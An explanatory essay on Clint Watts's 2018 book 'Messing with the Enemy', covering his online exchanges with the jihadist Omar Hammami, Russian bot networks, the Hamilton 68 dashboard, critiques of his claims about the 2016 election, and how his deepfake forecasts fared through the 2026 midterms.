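# Clint Watts's "Messing with the Enemy" (2018) and its warnings on online manipulation

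## What did Watts see and do online, and what did he conclude from it?

Clint Watts is a former US Army officer and FBI special agent who studies how terrorist groups and governments use social media to influence people. He graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point, served in the 101st Airborne Division and joined the FBI in 2002 to work on counterterrorism. He left, took a master's degree in 2005 and became executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, according to the Middlebury Institute (2017), where he had studied. He returned to the FBI in 2006 and had left again by the start of 2013. In Frontline's interview *Clint Watts* (2018), he said he worked on programmes, training and intelligence reform during this second period. He became known for online encounters that began through his hobby, a blog called Selected Wisdom.

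Harper published *Messing with the Enemy* in May 2018. The book covers al-Qaeda's move onto social media, the rise of the Islamic State, Watts's conversations with an American jihadist, and the Russian accounts that began to harass him in 2014. It ends with a warning that artificial intelligence will make manipulation more effective.

### Omar Hammami

Omar Hammami grew up in Daphne, Alabama, with a Syrian-born Muslim father and a Christian mother. The World (2013) reported that he played soccer, went to Bible camp and hung out with friends at Waffle House. In 2006, after stays in Toronto and Cairo, he reached Somalia and joined the Islamist fighters who soon became al-Shabaab, an insurgent group that later pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda. There he recorded rap songs about jihad and put them on YouTube.

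Hammami benefited from the arrival of YouTube. Al-Qaeda's supporters had previously gathered in password-protected forums, where administrators decided who could join and what they could say. In *Terror Network*, an extract from the book, Watts describes how YouTube ended that control after 2005, because anyone could upload a video or comment on one, and young supporters preferred combat footage to sermons. It is less clear how many people Hammami recruited. In *Omar and Carfizzi*, the book's first chapter, Watts remarks that he sat through more Pentagon slide shows of Hammami's rhymes than he saw foreigners join al-Shabaab.

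By early 2012 Hammami had fallen out with his commanders. Ahmed Godane, al-Shabaab's leader, had declared allegiance to al-Qaeda without the full consent of his council, and he was jailing or killing his rivals. Hammami, by now sure of his own importance, offered him advice on running a more inclusive movement. Godane sent men to fetch him, but Hammami guessed that they meant him harm and fled. On 16 March he appeared on YouTube, alone in front of a flag, and said that al-Shabaab might be trying to kill him.

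Three days later, Watts and Lebovich (2012) proposed in *Hammami's Plight Amidst Al-Shabaab and Al-Qaeda's Game of Thrones* that Western governments show the video in communities where al-Shabaab looked for young men to recruit. As evidence that this might work, they noted that the administrators of a jihadist forum had banned all discussion of the video. They thought Hammami was probably a "convenient pawn" and that al-Shabaab would hardly notice his loss.

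That spring Hammami also posted an autobiography. Watts picked out the worst parts and published them on his blog as "6 Reasons NOT to Join Shabaab: Courtesy Omar Hammami". The reasons included a waterborne illness, bad treatment by trainers and fellow foreigners, and the prospect of being murdered by one's own boss. Watts meant the post partly as a joke. Then J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism who had been exchanging private messages with Hammami, called to tell him that Hammami read the blog.

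On the evening of 5 January 2013, someone in Somalia tagged Watts in a tweet about a man named Aslam Awan, with a link to a newspaper article. Watts didn't recognize the name. He suspected that the tweet came from Hammami or one of Hammami's friends, and shortly afterwards Hammami's account, @abumamerican, became active again after months of near silence.

The exchange that followed lasted about six months, and Watts described it in June 2018 to the US public radio programme Fresh Air (2018). His FBI training had taught him to build rapport first, so he did not ask why Hammami had made such a terrible choice. They talked about growing up in Missouri and Alabama, soccer, and television shows they had both liked. Watts later asked more deliberate questions, including whether Hammami saw himself as a member of al-Qaeda. Hammami said he did not, though he believed in what it was doing. When Watts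 pressed him, Hammami wrote that after al-Qaeda there would be a "broad-based jihad", which Watts came to read as an early description of the Islamic State.

Watts was one of many Americans in these conversations. In *The Tweeting Jihadi Expat*, Allen cites a profile by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, which reports that security analysts traded Star Wars references with Hammami and that hardly anyone was rude. Some of them hoped to talk him out of violence. Berger kept urging him to surrender to US authorities. In recollections that The Dish excerpted after Hammami's death, Berger says Hammami replied that he would come home only "in a body bag".

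Watts had a colder aim, which did not require Hammami to repent. Each time Hammami complained in public, in English, to an American, a young man thinking of going to Somalia could see that al-Shabaab was split and that it turned on foreigners who argued. Watts only needed the complaints to continue, and he thought Hammami was vain enough to keep talking, even though Hammami understood perfectly well how the blog was using his words.

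In March 2013 the US government put Hammami on a most-wanted list and offered $5 million for information leading to his capture. On 25 April a gunman shot him in the neck in a tea shop, and he tweeted about it the same night. An Associated Press report that week, *American jihadi in Somalia tweets on assassination attempt*, quotes Watts's guess that if a war inside al-Shabaab was coming, it would come soon. The war came in June, when the group killed two prominent dissenters, and Hammami's protector, Mukhtar Robow, fled to his own clan. On 12 September al-Shabaab killed Hammami too, according to The Intercept (2015), which drew on interviews with a serving member.

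Watts told Fresh Air that he does not know what the government gained from his conversations with Hammami. He was "pretty confident" that some would-be recruits saw them and decided against joining al-Shabaab, but added that they may have gone to Syria instead. Nobody has counted the people deterred, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The clearest signs that Hammami was hurting al-Shabaab also date from before he and Watts were first in contact: the forum ban of March 2012, and a statement that December in which the group attacked his "narcissistic pursuit of fame". Both were responses to videos that Hammami had made without any help from Watts. A commentary on War on the Rocks, a national security website, predicted that his departure would do the group little harm in the near term, since he had no following inside it. Watts probably helped to keep in circulation a damaging story that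 Hammami and Godane had created.

### The wisdom of outliers

Several jihadists and sympathisers, including Hammami, read the blog, and Watts had started using such readers as a source of forecasts well before 2013.

Crowdsourcing, in which you ask a large group a question and trust the answer most of them give, was fashionable at the time. Watts tried it on terrorism and, by his own account, failed. He did better when he published a question, or a forecast he reckoned was about 80 per cent right, and waited for responses. People who would have ignored an email asking for help could not resist telling him in public that he was wrong, and terrorist sympathisers were especially quick to do so. He revised the forecast as the corrections came in. He paid most attention to the unusual answers, weighing them against one another and then watching for events that would show one of them coming true.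 He calls this the wisdom of outliers.

*Hunting for Foxes*, a December 2011 article by Watts and John E. Brennan (not the later CIA director), gives the survey numbers. On 2 January 2011, Watts asked online what would follow if Osama bin Laden died. A little over 30 visitors answered, and he put the questions separately to 30 professionals. Both groups kept choosing "status quo/no change". People who chose something else tended to explain why in the comment box, and their comments were the most useful part of the results. So on 27 April, Watts and Brennan opened a longer survey, with 11 questions about al-Qaeda's future, and this time looked for unusual answers. It drew 325 people. Five days after it opened, US forces killed bin Laden. That morning, Watts and Brennan opened a third survey, which 160 people answered.

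Watts and Brennan counted an answer as an outlier if no more than about 5 per cent of respondents had picked it. They applied the same cut-off to people's education, profession and sources of information. They named the resulting types after the psychologist Philip Tetlock's two kinds of forecaster, hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones.

| | Typical answers | Outlying answers |
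|---|---|---|
| **Typical background** | Hedgehog | Brown fox |
| **Unusual background** | Groundhog | Red fox |

They picked out 13 red foxes and 14 brown ones for a closer look.

The article's main example is the question of who would lead al-Qaeda next. Most people chose Ayman al-Zawahiri, the deputy the Western media always named. Only 5 of 130 chose Sayf al-Adel, a veteran few outsiders had heard of. Early reports identified al-Adel as interim leader, but Zawahiri eventually got the job, as most people had predicted.

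Watts gave a better example on Fresh Air in 2018. Some outliers had compared bin Laden to the lid on a pressure cooker because he kept telling his followers to be patient. They predicted that without him, his followers would rush to found a caliphate, which is roughly what happened over the next three years.

A list of rare answers is long, so one of them will usually turn out to be right. To show that the method can forecast, one would have to choose the promising outliers beforehand and keep score over many questions, including those where the strange answer was wrong. Watts and Brennan acknowledged that a single experiment could not tell them which outliers deserved attention, and they asked for tests on the scale of those run by Tetlock, who had collected more than 27,000 expert judgments. In practice, they proposed polling the analysts in an intelligence agency, finding the few who disagree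 with the agency's view, and giving them time and staff to work out their case. For that purpose the method seems sensible, and it is cheap. By February 2012 Watts was also polling the retirement-income industry, and he told ThinkAdvisor (2012) that he was not interested in eight or ten people who all give the same answer.

### Trolls, bots and Alaska

Watts's practice of publishing forecasts and waiting for strangers to object also attracted trolls, people who post to provoke or discredit others. In January 2014 he co-wrote an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that raised the possibility of dealing with Ahrar al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group, and trolls began to call him a supporter of extremists. He was used to abuse from jihadists, who would argue for a while and then drop the subject, but these accounts kept going. They presented themselves as ordinary Europeans and Americans, but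 Watts (2017) later told the US Senate, in *Clint Watts' Testimony*, that their aggression, phrasing and timing had looked unnatural to him. Berger and Andrew Weisburd, another analyst of online extremism, were noticing the same thing.

Some of the accounts overlapped with those around the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that favoured the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. The group had once taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report about the White House that sent share prices down. In *Trolling for Trump*, Weisburd, Watts and Berger (2016) describe a division of labour. Trolls sowed doubt about a critic of Assad, "honeypot" accounts posing as attractive young women won people's trust, and, they believed, hackers exploited the clicks on links that the others had sent.

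In spring 2014 the same network began promoting a petition on the White House website titled "Alaska Back to Russia". Joke petitions were common there, but this one quickly gathered more than 39,000 signatures. At least one member of the public was suspicious. M.K. (2014), in *Ignore The Russians*, a counter-petition of 4 April, called the Alaska petition the product of a disturbed mind, which might belong to one person or to "a unit of some government".

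Watts and his colleagues looked at who was spreading the link. Thousands of Russian-language accounts had been tweeting it for weeks before journalists noticed. Among people who share an ordinary petition, some have many followers and follow few accounts, some have few followers and follow many, and most lie in between, so a plot of these counts looks something like a bell curve. The counts for these accounts rose in fixed increments and formed parallel lines on a plot, which Watts compared to a set of blinds over a window. Human accounts do not form that pattern, and these were social bots, accounts that software runs under the guise of a person.

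Other signs were consistent with this. The accounts posted huge volumes of messages at nearly all hours. The people in their profile pictures looked too happy, like those in the sample photo that comes with a new picture frame. The whole group would change subject almost simultaneously. They also shared links to the same articles, very often from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state news outlets.

Regular follower ratios and round-the-clock posting are good evidence of automation, but anyone can run bots. A fondness for RT is evidence of a political line, but a sincere admirer of Moscow might share it. The attribution to the Russian government depends on the combination of signs and on long monitoring. Weisburd and colleagues tracked more than 7,000 accounts over 30 months, and they regard the match in timing and content with RT and Sputnik as the most telling indicator.

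The match was close in July 2016, when the two outlets ran a false story that terrorists were overrunning Incirlik, a US airbase in Turkey. Within 78 minutes, more than 4,000 tweets traced back to accounts already on the three men's list. The men still could not tell who ran the accounts, and they conceded that "useful idiots" and innocent bystanders were mixed in with the accounts that Russia controlled.

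Watts called himself "not the foremost Russian expert" at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* in March 2017. He said he came to the subject of active measures, the Soviet and Russian term for covert political influence abroad, "mostly because active measures came after me".

In 2014 the accounts posted mainly about Syria and Ukraine, where Moscow had an obvious interest. From the end of that year they took up American disputes, including the Black Lives Matter protests and the standoff between the Bundy family of ranchers and the federal government. The case that worried Watts most was Jade Helm, a US military exercise in the Southwest in the summer of 2015. According to a rumour, the Obama administration was going to use the exercise to declare martial law and confiscate guns. Watts saw the accounts he knew from 2014 pick up the rumour and amplify it, though he does not think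 Russians invented it. He also saw friends post it in his Facebook feed, and he could not tell where it had started. When people turned out to protest, he wondered whether the false appearance of a crowd online had led them to expect a crowd in person.

This is weak evidence of Russian influence, because Watts had no way to measure how many believers saw the rumour through a Russian account, or how many would have missed it otherwise. He did learn from it how such an influence operation (an organised effort to change what a population believes or does) could work inside the United States, by finding a dispute that people already care about, joining both sides, and making it look bigger than it is. He puzzled over the purpose for most of the year.

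Watts began ending his briefings on the Islamic State with a few slides on Russia. The counterterrorism officials in the room were interested, but none of them had the job of doing anything about it. In October 2015 he wrote publicly about the "pro-Russian, Western-looking accounts" on Facebook and Twitter, and a few weeks later the FBI told his think tank that he had been the target of a cyberattack. By then the accounts were turning to the presidential race, and what followed led him to claim that Russia tipped the 2016 election.

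### The preference bubble

Watts gives much the same explanation for why his own friends passed on a rumour about martial law as he does for the Islamic State's popularity online. He calls it the preference bubble. The writer Eli Pariser had already described a "filter bubble", in which algorithms decide what a person sees. Watts, as The Jordan Harbinger Show summarises him, extends the idea to include the user's role.

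The platform and its users therefore both create the bubble. When a user clicks "like", the platform serves more of the same. But people also follow those they agree with and avoid the rest, and they would do so without an algorithm, Watts argued in a talk that CyberWire's *Idols of the tribe and the marketplace* (2019) reports. An outsider who wants to get in has to look like someone the user would have chosen anyway. Watts had explained to the senators that an outsider could do this by collecting the profiles of people in Wisconsin, finding the most common words in them, and building new accounts with those words and matching pictures.

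Watts names three effects. With clickbait populism, posts that serve the crowd's preferences get the attention, so people write more of them. With social media nationalism, a set of beliefs shared online becomes an identity that people stick to and defend. With the death of expertise, a phrase Tom Nichols used as the title of a 2017 book, these online crowds give a popular opinion as much weight as an informed one.

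Researchers can test how much the algorithm contributes to this by changing what people see. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) did so on Facebook around the 2020 US election in *Like-minded political sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. About half of the content the typical American user saw came from like-minded sources, so the bubble was real but incomplete. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they cut like-minded content by about a third for three months. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their dislike of the opposing party, extremity of views and belief in false claims did not measurably change.

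Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the prominence of hostile posts without changing the sources. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X. It moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down for some users, whose feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. It moved them up for others, whose feelings cooled by about the same amount.

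Two points is a small change, but the experiment lasted only ten days. Together, the two results fit poorly with Watts's account of the bubble and somewhat better with his clickbait populism, since hearing mostly from one's own side did little over three months, while the amount of hostility in the feed made a difference within days. Neither experiment manipulated the other half of his theory, the choices people make over years about whom to follow and whom to block.

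## How did reviewers judge the book, and does its account of 2016 stand up?

Reviewers mostly liked the book, especially where Watts describes things he did himself. Publishers Weekly (2018), in *Messing with the Enemy*, called it "timely, occasionally chilling" and thought his personal stories, which start with pranks he played as a West Point cadet, showed how easily anyone can be fooled. Steve Donoghue's *Messing with the Enemy by Clint Watts* (2018), in Open Letters Review, described Watts as "uniquely qualified" to write about misinformation as a weapon. Major Lee Hayward's *Book Review* in the Australian Army Journal recommended the book to military leaders of all ranks. A graduate student, in American University's *Book Review*, found it "hard to fault" but wanted something on protecting the internet's infrastructure and expected other readers to ask for more detailed policies.

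Katherine Voyles, in Task & Purpose's *An Alarming Guide To The National Security Dangers Of Social Media*, counted the portraits of false American accounts among the book's liveliest passages. Well-known Americans retweeted one of these accounts, @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party. It belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran such accounts before and after the 2016 election. Voyles also warned readers not to expect an in-depth look at government programmes. E. Phil Morgan, in *Trolling the Truth*, praised the "solid analysis" of preference bubbles. Morgan and Watts share a connection to the Middlebury Institute, where Morgan is a professor emeritus and Watts took his master's degree.

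Joshua Sinai, a security analyst, reviewed the book for The Washington Times (2018) and thought it well informed. He reported Watts's blunt view that killing terrorists has done more to reduce their influence than any American counter-messaging, even though Watts had himself spent months on the Hammami exchange. Sinai thought Watts overstated how much social bots change people's behaviour. He also found the account of the 2016 election "overly partisan", because a badly managed campaign could explain Hillary Clinton's defeat just as easily.

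### The case against the Russia chapters

The most thorough criticism is in Law & Liberty's *Surviving Russophobia*. The reviewer thought Watts had made one of the stronger cases for worrying about Russia, but was still unpersuaded. The reviewer considered the terrorism chapters the best in the book. Other writers had already described how the Islamic State overtook al-Qaeda online, but Watts had talked to the people involved, and the reviewer thought his correspondence with Hammami made the book worth reading.

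The reviewer accepts that Russia did everything Watts accuses it of, but doubts that it made any noticeable difference to American life. Watts reports that Russia spent more than $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in 2016, but doesn't say how much everyone else spent. The Trump and Clinton campaigns together spent more than $80 million on theirs, about 800 times as much, and there is little evidence that such advertisements change anyone's views. America also has plenty of its own trolls, who work for free and, in the reviewer's opinion, are better at trolling than Russia's.

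The reviewer also finds a contradiction in the book. Watts urges readers to trust the national security establishment, yet he describes a few dozen trolls on a tiny budget repeatedly outwitting it. He attributes this partly to American scruples about manipulating other democracies. The reviewer replies that the United States regularly tries to influence foreign elections.

They also disagree about the white nationalists who shouted pro-Russian slogans in Charlottesville in 2017. Watts suggests that their affection for Russia was new and came from propaganda. But Francis Parker Yockey, a leading figure of postwar white nationalism, had openly hoped for a Soviet victory in the Cold War. His example shows that such sympathy is old, though not how common it was. Watts was still relying on this kind of evidence in August 2018, when he told Frontline about T-shirts saying the wearer would rather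 be a Russian than a Democrat. By then Trump had been praising Vladimir Putin for years, which could explain the T-shirts without any influence from trolls.

### Michigan and Wisconsin

Watts's book says that Russia "absolutely influenced" the election and helped Trump win Michigan and Wisconsin. Nick Schifrin asked him for proof in PBS NewsHour's *Russia hacked U.S. minds and undermined democracy, author says* (6 June 2018). Watts said the claim came "just from my analysis of watching it and looking at the votes". He noted that both states were very close and that Bernie Sanders had beaten Clinton in both primaries. Russian hackers then stole the Democratic National Committee's records, and the leak persuaded Sanders's supporters that the party had treated him unfairly. Many people also voted for Jill Stein, the Green candidate. He argued that with a margin of about one per cent, Russia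 could tip a state or two quite easily.

The timing weakens part of this. Sanders won those primaries in March and April 2016, and WikiLeaks didn't publish the committee's emails until July, so his victories show that Clinton was already weak in the two states. Watts also said that the story of Sanders's unfair treatment came "100 percent from a Russian action", but Sanders's supporters had been complaining about the party well before the leaked emails gave them better evidence.

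Winning Michigan and Wisconsin would not have made Clinton president. Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes, and without those two states' 26 he would still have had 280, ten more than he needed. Clinton would have had to win another of his states as well, such as Pennsylvania. Law & Liberty's reviewer missed this and agreed that the two states would have made her president. The reviewer's main objection still holds. When an election is close enough, "one could describe almost anything as definitive", including the weather or a candidate's travel schedule.

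Watts had a better answer on the advertisements. He told Frontline that they were the smallest part of the Russian effort and probably the least effective, since an outsider has to make an advertisement that looks American and then get people to share it. It is easier to reshare a picture or joke that the audience has already made. Russian accounts also organised rallies through Facebook and encouraged people to take photographs there, which gave the accounts more home-made material to post. The comparison with $80 million leaves out both the reshared material and the rallies.

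In the same interview, Watts said there was no way of knowing how far foreign actors had influenced the election, and that he didn't think anyone could put "a number of votes or a percentage" on it. This position is sensible but hard to reconcile with the book, because saying that Russia delivered a state requires at least a rough idea of how many votes it moved.

### What the Twitter records show

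The best available test is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. All had agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the people these respondents followed, and used Twitter's lists to find those that came from Russian accounts. They then checked whether respondents with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more.

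The researchers roughly estimated that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the operation's posts, and Facebook put the figure for its own platform at 126 million over two years. These figures support Watts's point that the advertising budget is a poor guide to reach. But in the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

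Even the figure of 4 is misleading, because most people got none in a typical week. One per cent of the participants accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their central estimate is that exposure moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest.

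A smaller shift than that comparison suggests could have decided a state. Trump's margin in Michigan was smaller, at about 0.2 points. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump also changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of about 0.4 points would have been enough in Wisconsin. That figure is well inside the interval, and a sample of 1,496 people is too small to exclude an effect of that size. The stronger evidence against Watts is that the posts went overwhelmingly to a small group of committed Republicans, who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

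The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It covers only Twitter and leaves out images and videos. It counts posts that appeared in a feed, whether or not anyone read them. It did not assign posts at random, so people who saw many of them may have differed in other ways from people who saw few.

Most importantly, the study does not cover the hacked and leaked emails, which were the main basis of Watts's answer to PBS. News organisations reported on them for months, so the emails reached people who never saw a Russian tweet. In *Cyberwar* (2018), which Eady and colleagues cite, Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that Russian hackers as well as trolls helped elect Trump. The 2023 study makes it unlikely that the trolls Watts had spent years watching decided the election, but it does not settle whether the emails did.

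The researchers also raise the possibility that the operation had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. That possibility is awkward for anyone who wrote a book like this one. Watts told PBS that Russia's real aim was to make Americans lose confidence in their institutions.

### Hamilton 68

Watts's most public dispute was over Hamilton 68, a website he built with Berger, Weisburd and Jonathon Morgan. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of a Washington think tank called the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017. The site followed about 600 Twitter accounts and displayed the hashtags, topics and links they posted most. Berger (2017), in *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, explained that the list included enthusiasts with no connection to the Russian government and people who might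 not realise they belonged to a pro-Russian network. The makers kept the account names secret.

Journalists tended to drop these qualifications and report that "Russian bots" were pushing whatever the dashboard showed. When Senator Al Franken resigned over allegations of sexual harassment, Newsweek reported that Hamilton 68 had found the campaign against him was "officially a Russian intelligence operation". Hamilton 68's team said it had found no such thing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

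Early in 2018 Watts told BuzzFeed that he was not "convinced on this bot thing" and that the story was "overdone". His think tank, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reposted the remarks in *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018). He thought a real person with a following, such as Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, had far more impact than a bot repeating that person's words. He had therefore already accepted much of the point about bots that Sinai made a few months later.

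In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard in *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, part of the Twitter Files. Twitter's staff had reconstructed the dashboard's secret list of accounts from its requests for data and concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". One executive, Yoel Roth, wanted to threaten to publish the list if the Alliance would not, but colleagues urged caution. Taibbi found that the list included a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. He called the project a scam and "digital McCarthyism".

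The Daily Dot reported that only 36 of the 644 accounts on the list had been registered in Russia. Taibbi said in a Consortium News interview that these included accounts of RT, Sputnik and Russian embassies, which had never hidden who they were.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replied that the Alliance had never presented the dashboard as a list of Russian bots. An algorithm had picked the most influential accounts in networks that engaged with Russian propaganda, so it was bound to include some real Americans, and nobody had checked every account by hand. On most days, the accounts' most common subjects were Ukraine, Russia and Syria. On #ReleaseTheMemo, a Republican campaign that news reports had blamed on Russia, the Alliance noted that Twitter's later data contained more than 5,000 mentions by accounts tied to foreign operations. The Alliance had said at the time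 that Russian-linked accounts were probably a "very, very small percentage" of the total. Taibbi, in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, called the reply "laughable and damning".

The registration figure is weaker evidence than Taibbi suggests, because a troll posing as an Ohioan has good reason not to register in Russia. The published method did contain the warnings its makers cite, but they had advertised a dashboard of Russian influence and kept the list secret, so a reporter or a lawyer in Chicago could not check who was on it. The method selected accounts by what they promoted, so it could not distinguish Russian agents from Americans who agreed with them. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018 and replaced it with one that follows only official and state-backed accounts.

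### The remedies

Watts's main proposal is an independent agency that would rate news outlets, as the magazine Consumer Reports rates washing machines. He told PBS that it should score each outlet on two scales, fact versus fiction and reporting versus opinion. He said he preferred this to having the government or the platforms decide what is true. Law & Liberty doubted that anyone could create such an agency and keep it non-partisan, and predicted that even a perfect one would face constant accusations of bias.

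NewsGuard, a company founded by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, launched something similar in August 2018, a few months after the book came out. It began publishing scores for news sites on nine criteria, including whether they keep news and opinion apart. Republican officials have since accused it of bias against conservative outlets, which it denies. The reviewer's prediction was good, although the accusation doesn't mean the ratings are wrong.

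Watts also wants Twitter to stop allowing anonymous accounts. This would hinder trolls but, as Law & Liberty objects, it would also ruin the site for dissidents organising against repressive governments. He told Frontline, more loosely, that platforms should make sure people are who they claim to be. A platform could verify identities privately and still let people post under false names, but dissidents would then have to trust it to keep the records from the police.

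Morgan quotes a more mischievous suggestion, that users should prank trolls and "feed" them misinformation. Watts had some success provoking jihadists, but on a public platform bystanders will read the false information too, and Watts found in 2014 that it can be hard to tell which accounts are trolls.

His advice to ordinary users is more cautious. He suggests they ask whether a source is competent to know something, what its motive is, where the information appeared and how the source obtained it. Law & Liberty's otherwise critical review recommended his advice on spotting false news. Watts admits that he has failed to follow it himself. He told PBS NewsHour that he had spaced out the vaccinations of his daughter, who is severely autistic, when she was small because he believed that too many at once could cause autism. He said his friends shared this worry, and he had chosen sources that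 told him what he wanted to believe.

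## Did AI bring the convincing fakes and fake people he expected?

The book ends with a general warning about AI, but Watts made his most specific forecasts three months after it came out, in a Frontline interview on 13 August 2018. The interviewer asked whether he worried about deepfakes, which are audio, video or images that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. He expected them to become so realistic that viewers could not tell whether an event was real. He thought anyone could then make a world figure appear to say almost anything, and a fake could help to win an election, mobilise a crowd "or even start a war".

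He also worried about social bots that pass the Turing test, in which a person chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. He imagined a hundred such bots that "engage with you thousands of times a day" and repeat one message until it changes what you think is true. He thought a few bots could already pass the test.

In his book, Watts said only that these things could happen and gave no dates, so it is hard to prove him wrong. He made firmer predictions in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (Watts, 2019), a written statement to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019. He expected Russia to acquire the technology and use it against its adversaries worldwide, and suspected that China would do the same and might overtake Russia. In the near term, he feared that deepfakes would bring crowds out under false pretences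 and set off violence, and he thought American diplomats and soldiers abroad would be prime targets. His example was India, where false stories on WhatsApp had recently fuelled violence. But those stories were mostly ordinary rumours, so the example also suggests that false stories can fuel mob violence without sophisticated fakes.

For these predictions to come true, people have to be able to make the fakes and choose to use them, and the fakes have to affect those who see them. The evidence differs a good deal from one point to the next, and some of the best evidence on use comes from Watts himself.

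### What Watts found at Microsoft

Microsoft bought Watts's company, Miburo, in 2022, and he went on to run the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, a team that tracks influence operations by governments. The team's April 2024 report, *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election*, found that Russia, China and Iran had all used generative AI since the previous summer, as Watts had predicted Russia and China would. But the results rarely reached many people, and the team had seen only a few cases in which they deceived an audience. Fake news stories with a real news organisation's logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed.

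The analysts also described when AI fakes do work. A little AI-made audio laid over genuine footage convinced more people than a wholly invented video, and it cost less. Audio alone did better than video, because a voice is easier to imitate and gives the listener fewer clues that it is fake. People were easier to fool in a phone call or private message, during a crisis, or with an imitation of someone they did not know well. The team's example was faked audio of a politician and a journalist that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election. For the United States, they worried more about fakes of local election workers than of the candidates.

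At a conference in September 2024, Watts said that audiences are "remarkably brilliant" at detecting deepfakes in crowds, but that people tend to get duped when they are alone, according to The Washington Times (2024). On a public platform, a single person who has watched Vladimir Putin for years can notice that his face looks wrong and tell everyone else.

His team had by then logged hundreds of government uses of AI over 14 months. Watts said at the same conference, covered in Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, that all the Russian groups his team followed had tried deepfakes and then gone back to "small video manipulations". China used AI more heavily. Its propagandists made AI news anchors and a fake recording of a Taiwanese politician endorsing a rival, but the anchors looked uncanny and the recording was quickly taken down. Watts thought the Chinese were using AI to make up for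 a shortage of people who knew the West well. His 2019 suspicion about China was therefore right about the amount of use, though the extra use seems to have achieved little.

He also said that the most overlooked use of language models was to write more material in foreign languages. He had never seen an AI come up with a story that sticks.

Other counts from 2024 agree with his. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing, were seven times as common as AI-made content in the election misinformation it documented. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* cites this figure and gives examples, such as a video of Kamala Harris slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed in October that audiences treated most deepfakes as memes rather than as credible evidence.

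All these counts include only the fakes that somebody caught. That matters little for a video of a president, which thousands of people will check, but much more for a phone call or private message, where Watts thought AI would deceive best. Microsoft had warned in April that if a sophisticated deepfake appeared before the November vote, its makers would probably have used a tool not yet released.

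### The 2026 midterms

Video generators improved greatly over the next two years, and deepfakes became a prominent part of Russia's effort in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes fake celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats in the weeks before the election. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the two intelligence committees, blamed Russia. DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that they described China's efforts as more targeted.

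A day after early voting opened in Texas, AI-made videos accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate and a former teacher, of sexually assaulting a pupil. The real former student denied it and said the videos were fake. Researchers traced them to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Another article from the same small news site, *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), counted three Democratic Senate candidates among the operation's targets.

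Watts's reasoning in 2024 implies that the celebrity videos should have done badly, because audiences know those faces. The Talarico videos were better designed, since voters did not know what the former student looked or sounded like, and some were already voting. These cases leave little doubt that foreign governments can make such fakes and will use them in an American election, as Watts expected, but they are not evidence that the videos changed any votes. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reports that researchers who follow these operations regarded the Russian effort as a renewal of earlier tactics.

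### What Storm-1516 achieves

Storm-1516 was working long before the midterms, and its usual method, which Microsoft described in 2024, does not depend on deepfakes. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist tells a false story in a video, on a channel set up for the purpose. Seemingly unconnected websites, some of them in the Middle East and Africa, then report the story. After days or weeks, Americans repeat it, probably without knowing where it came from. By September 2026 the operation had been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence, as DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes.

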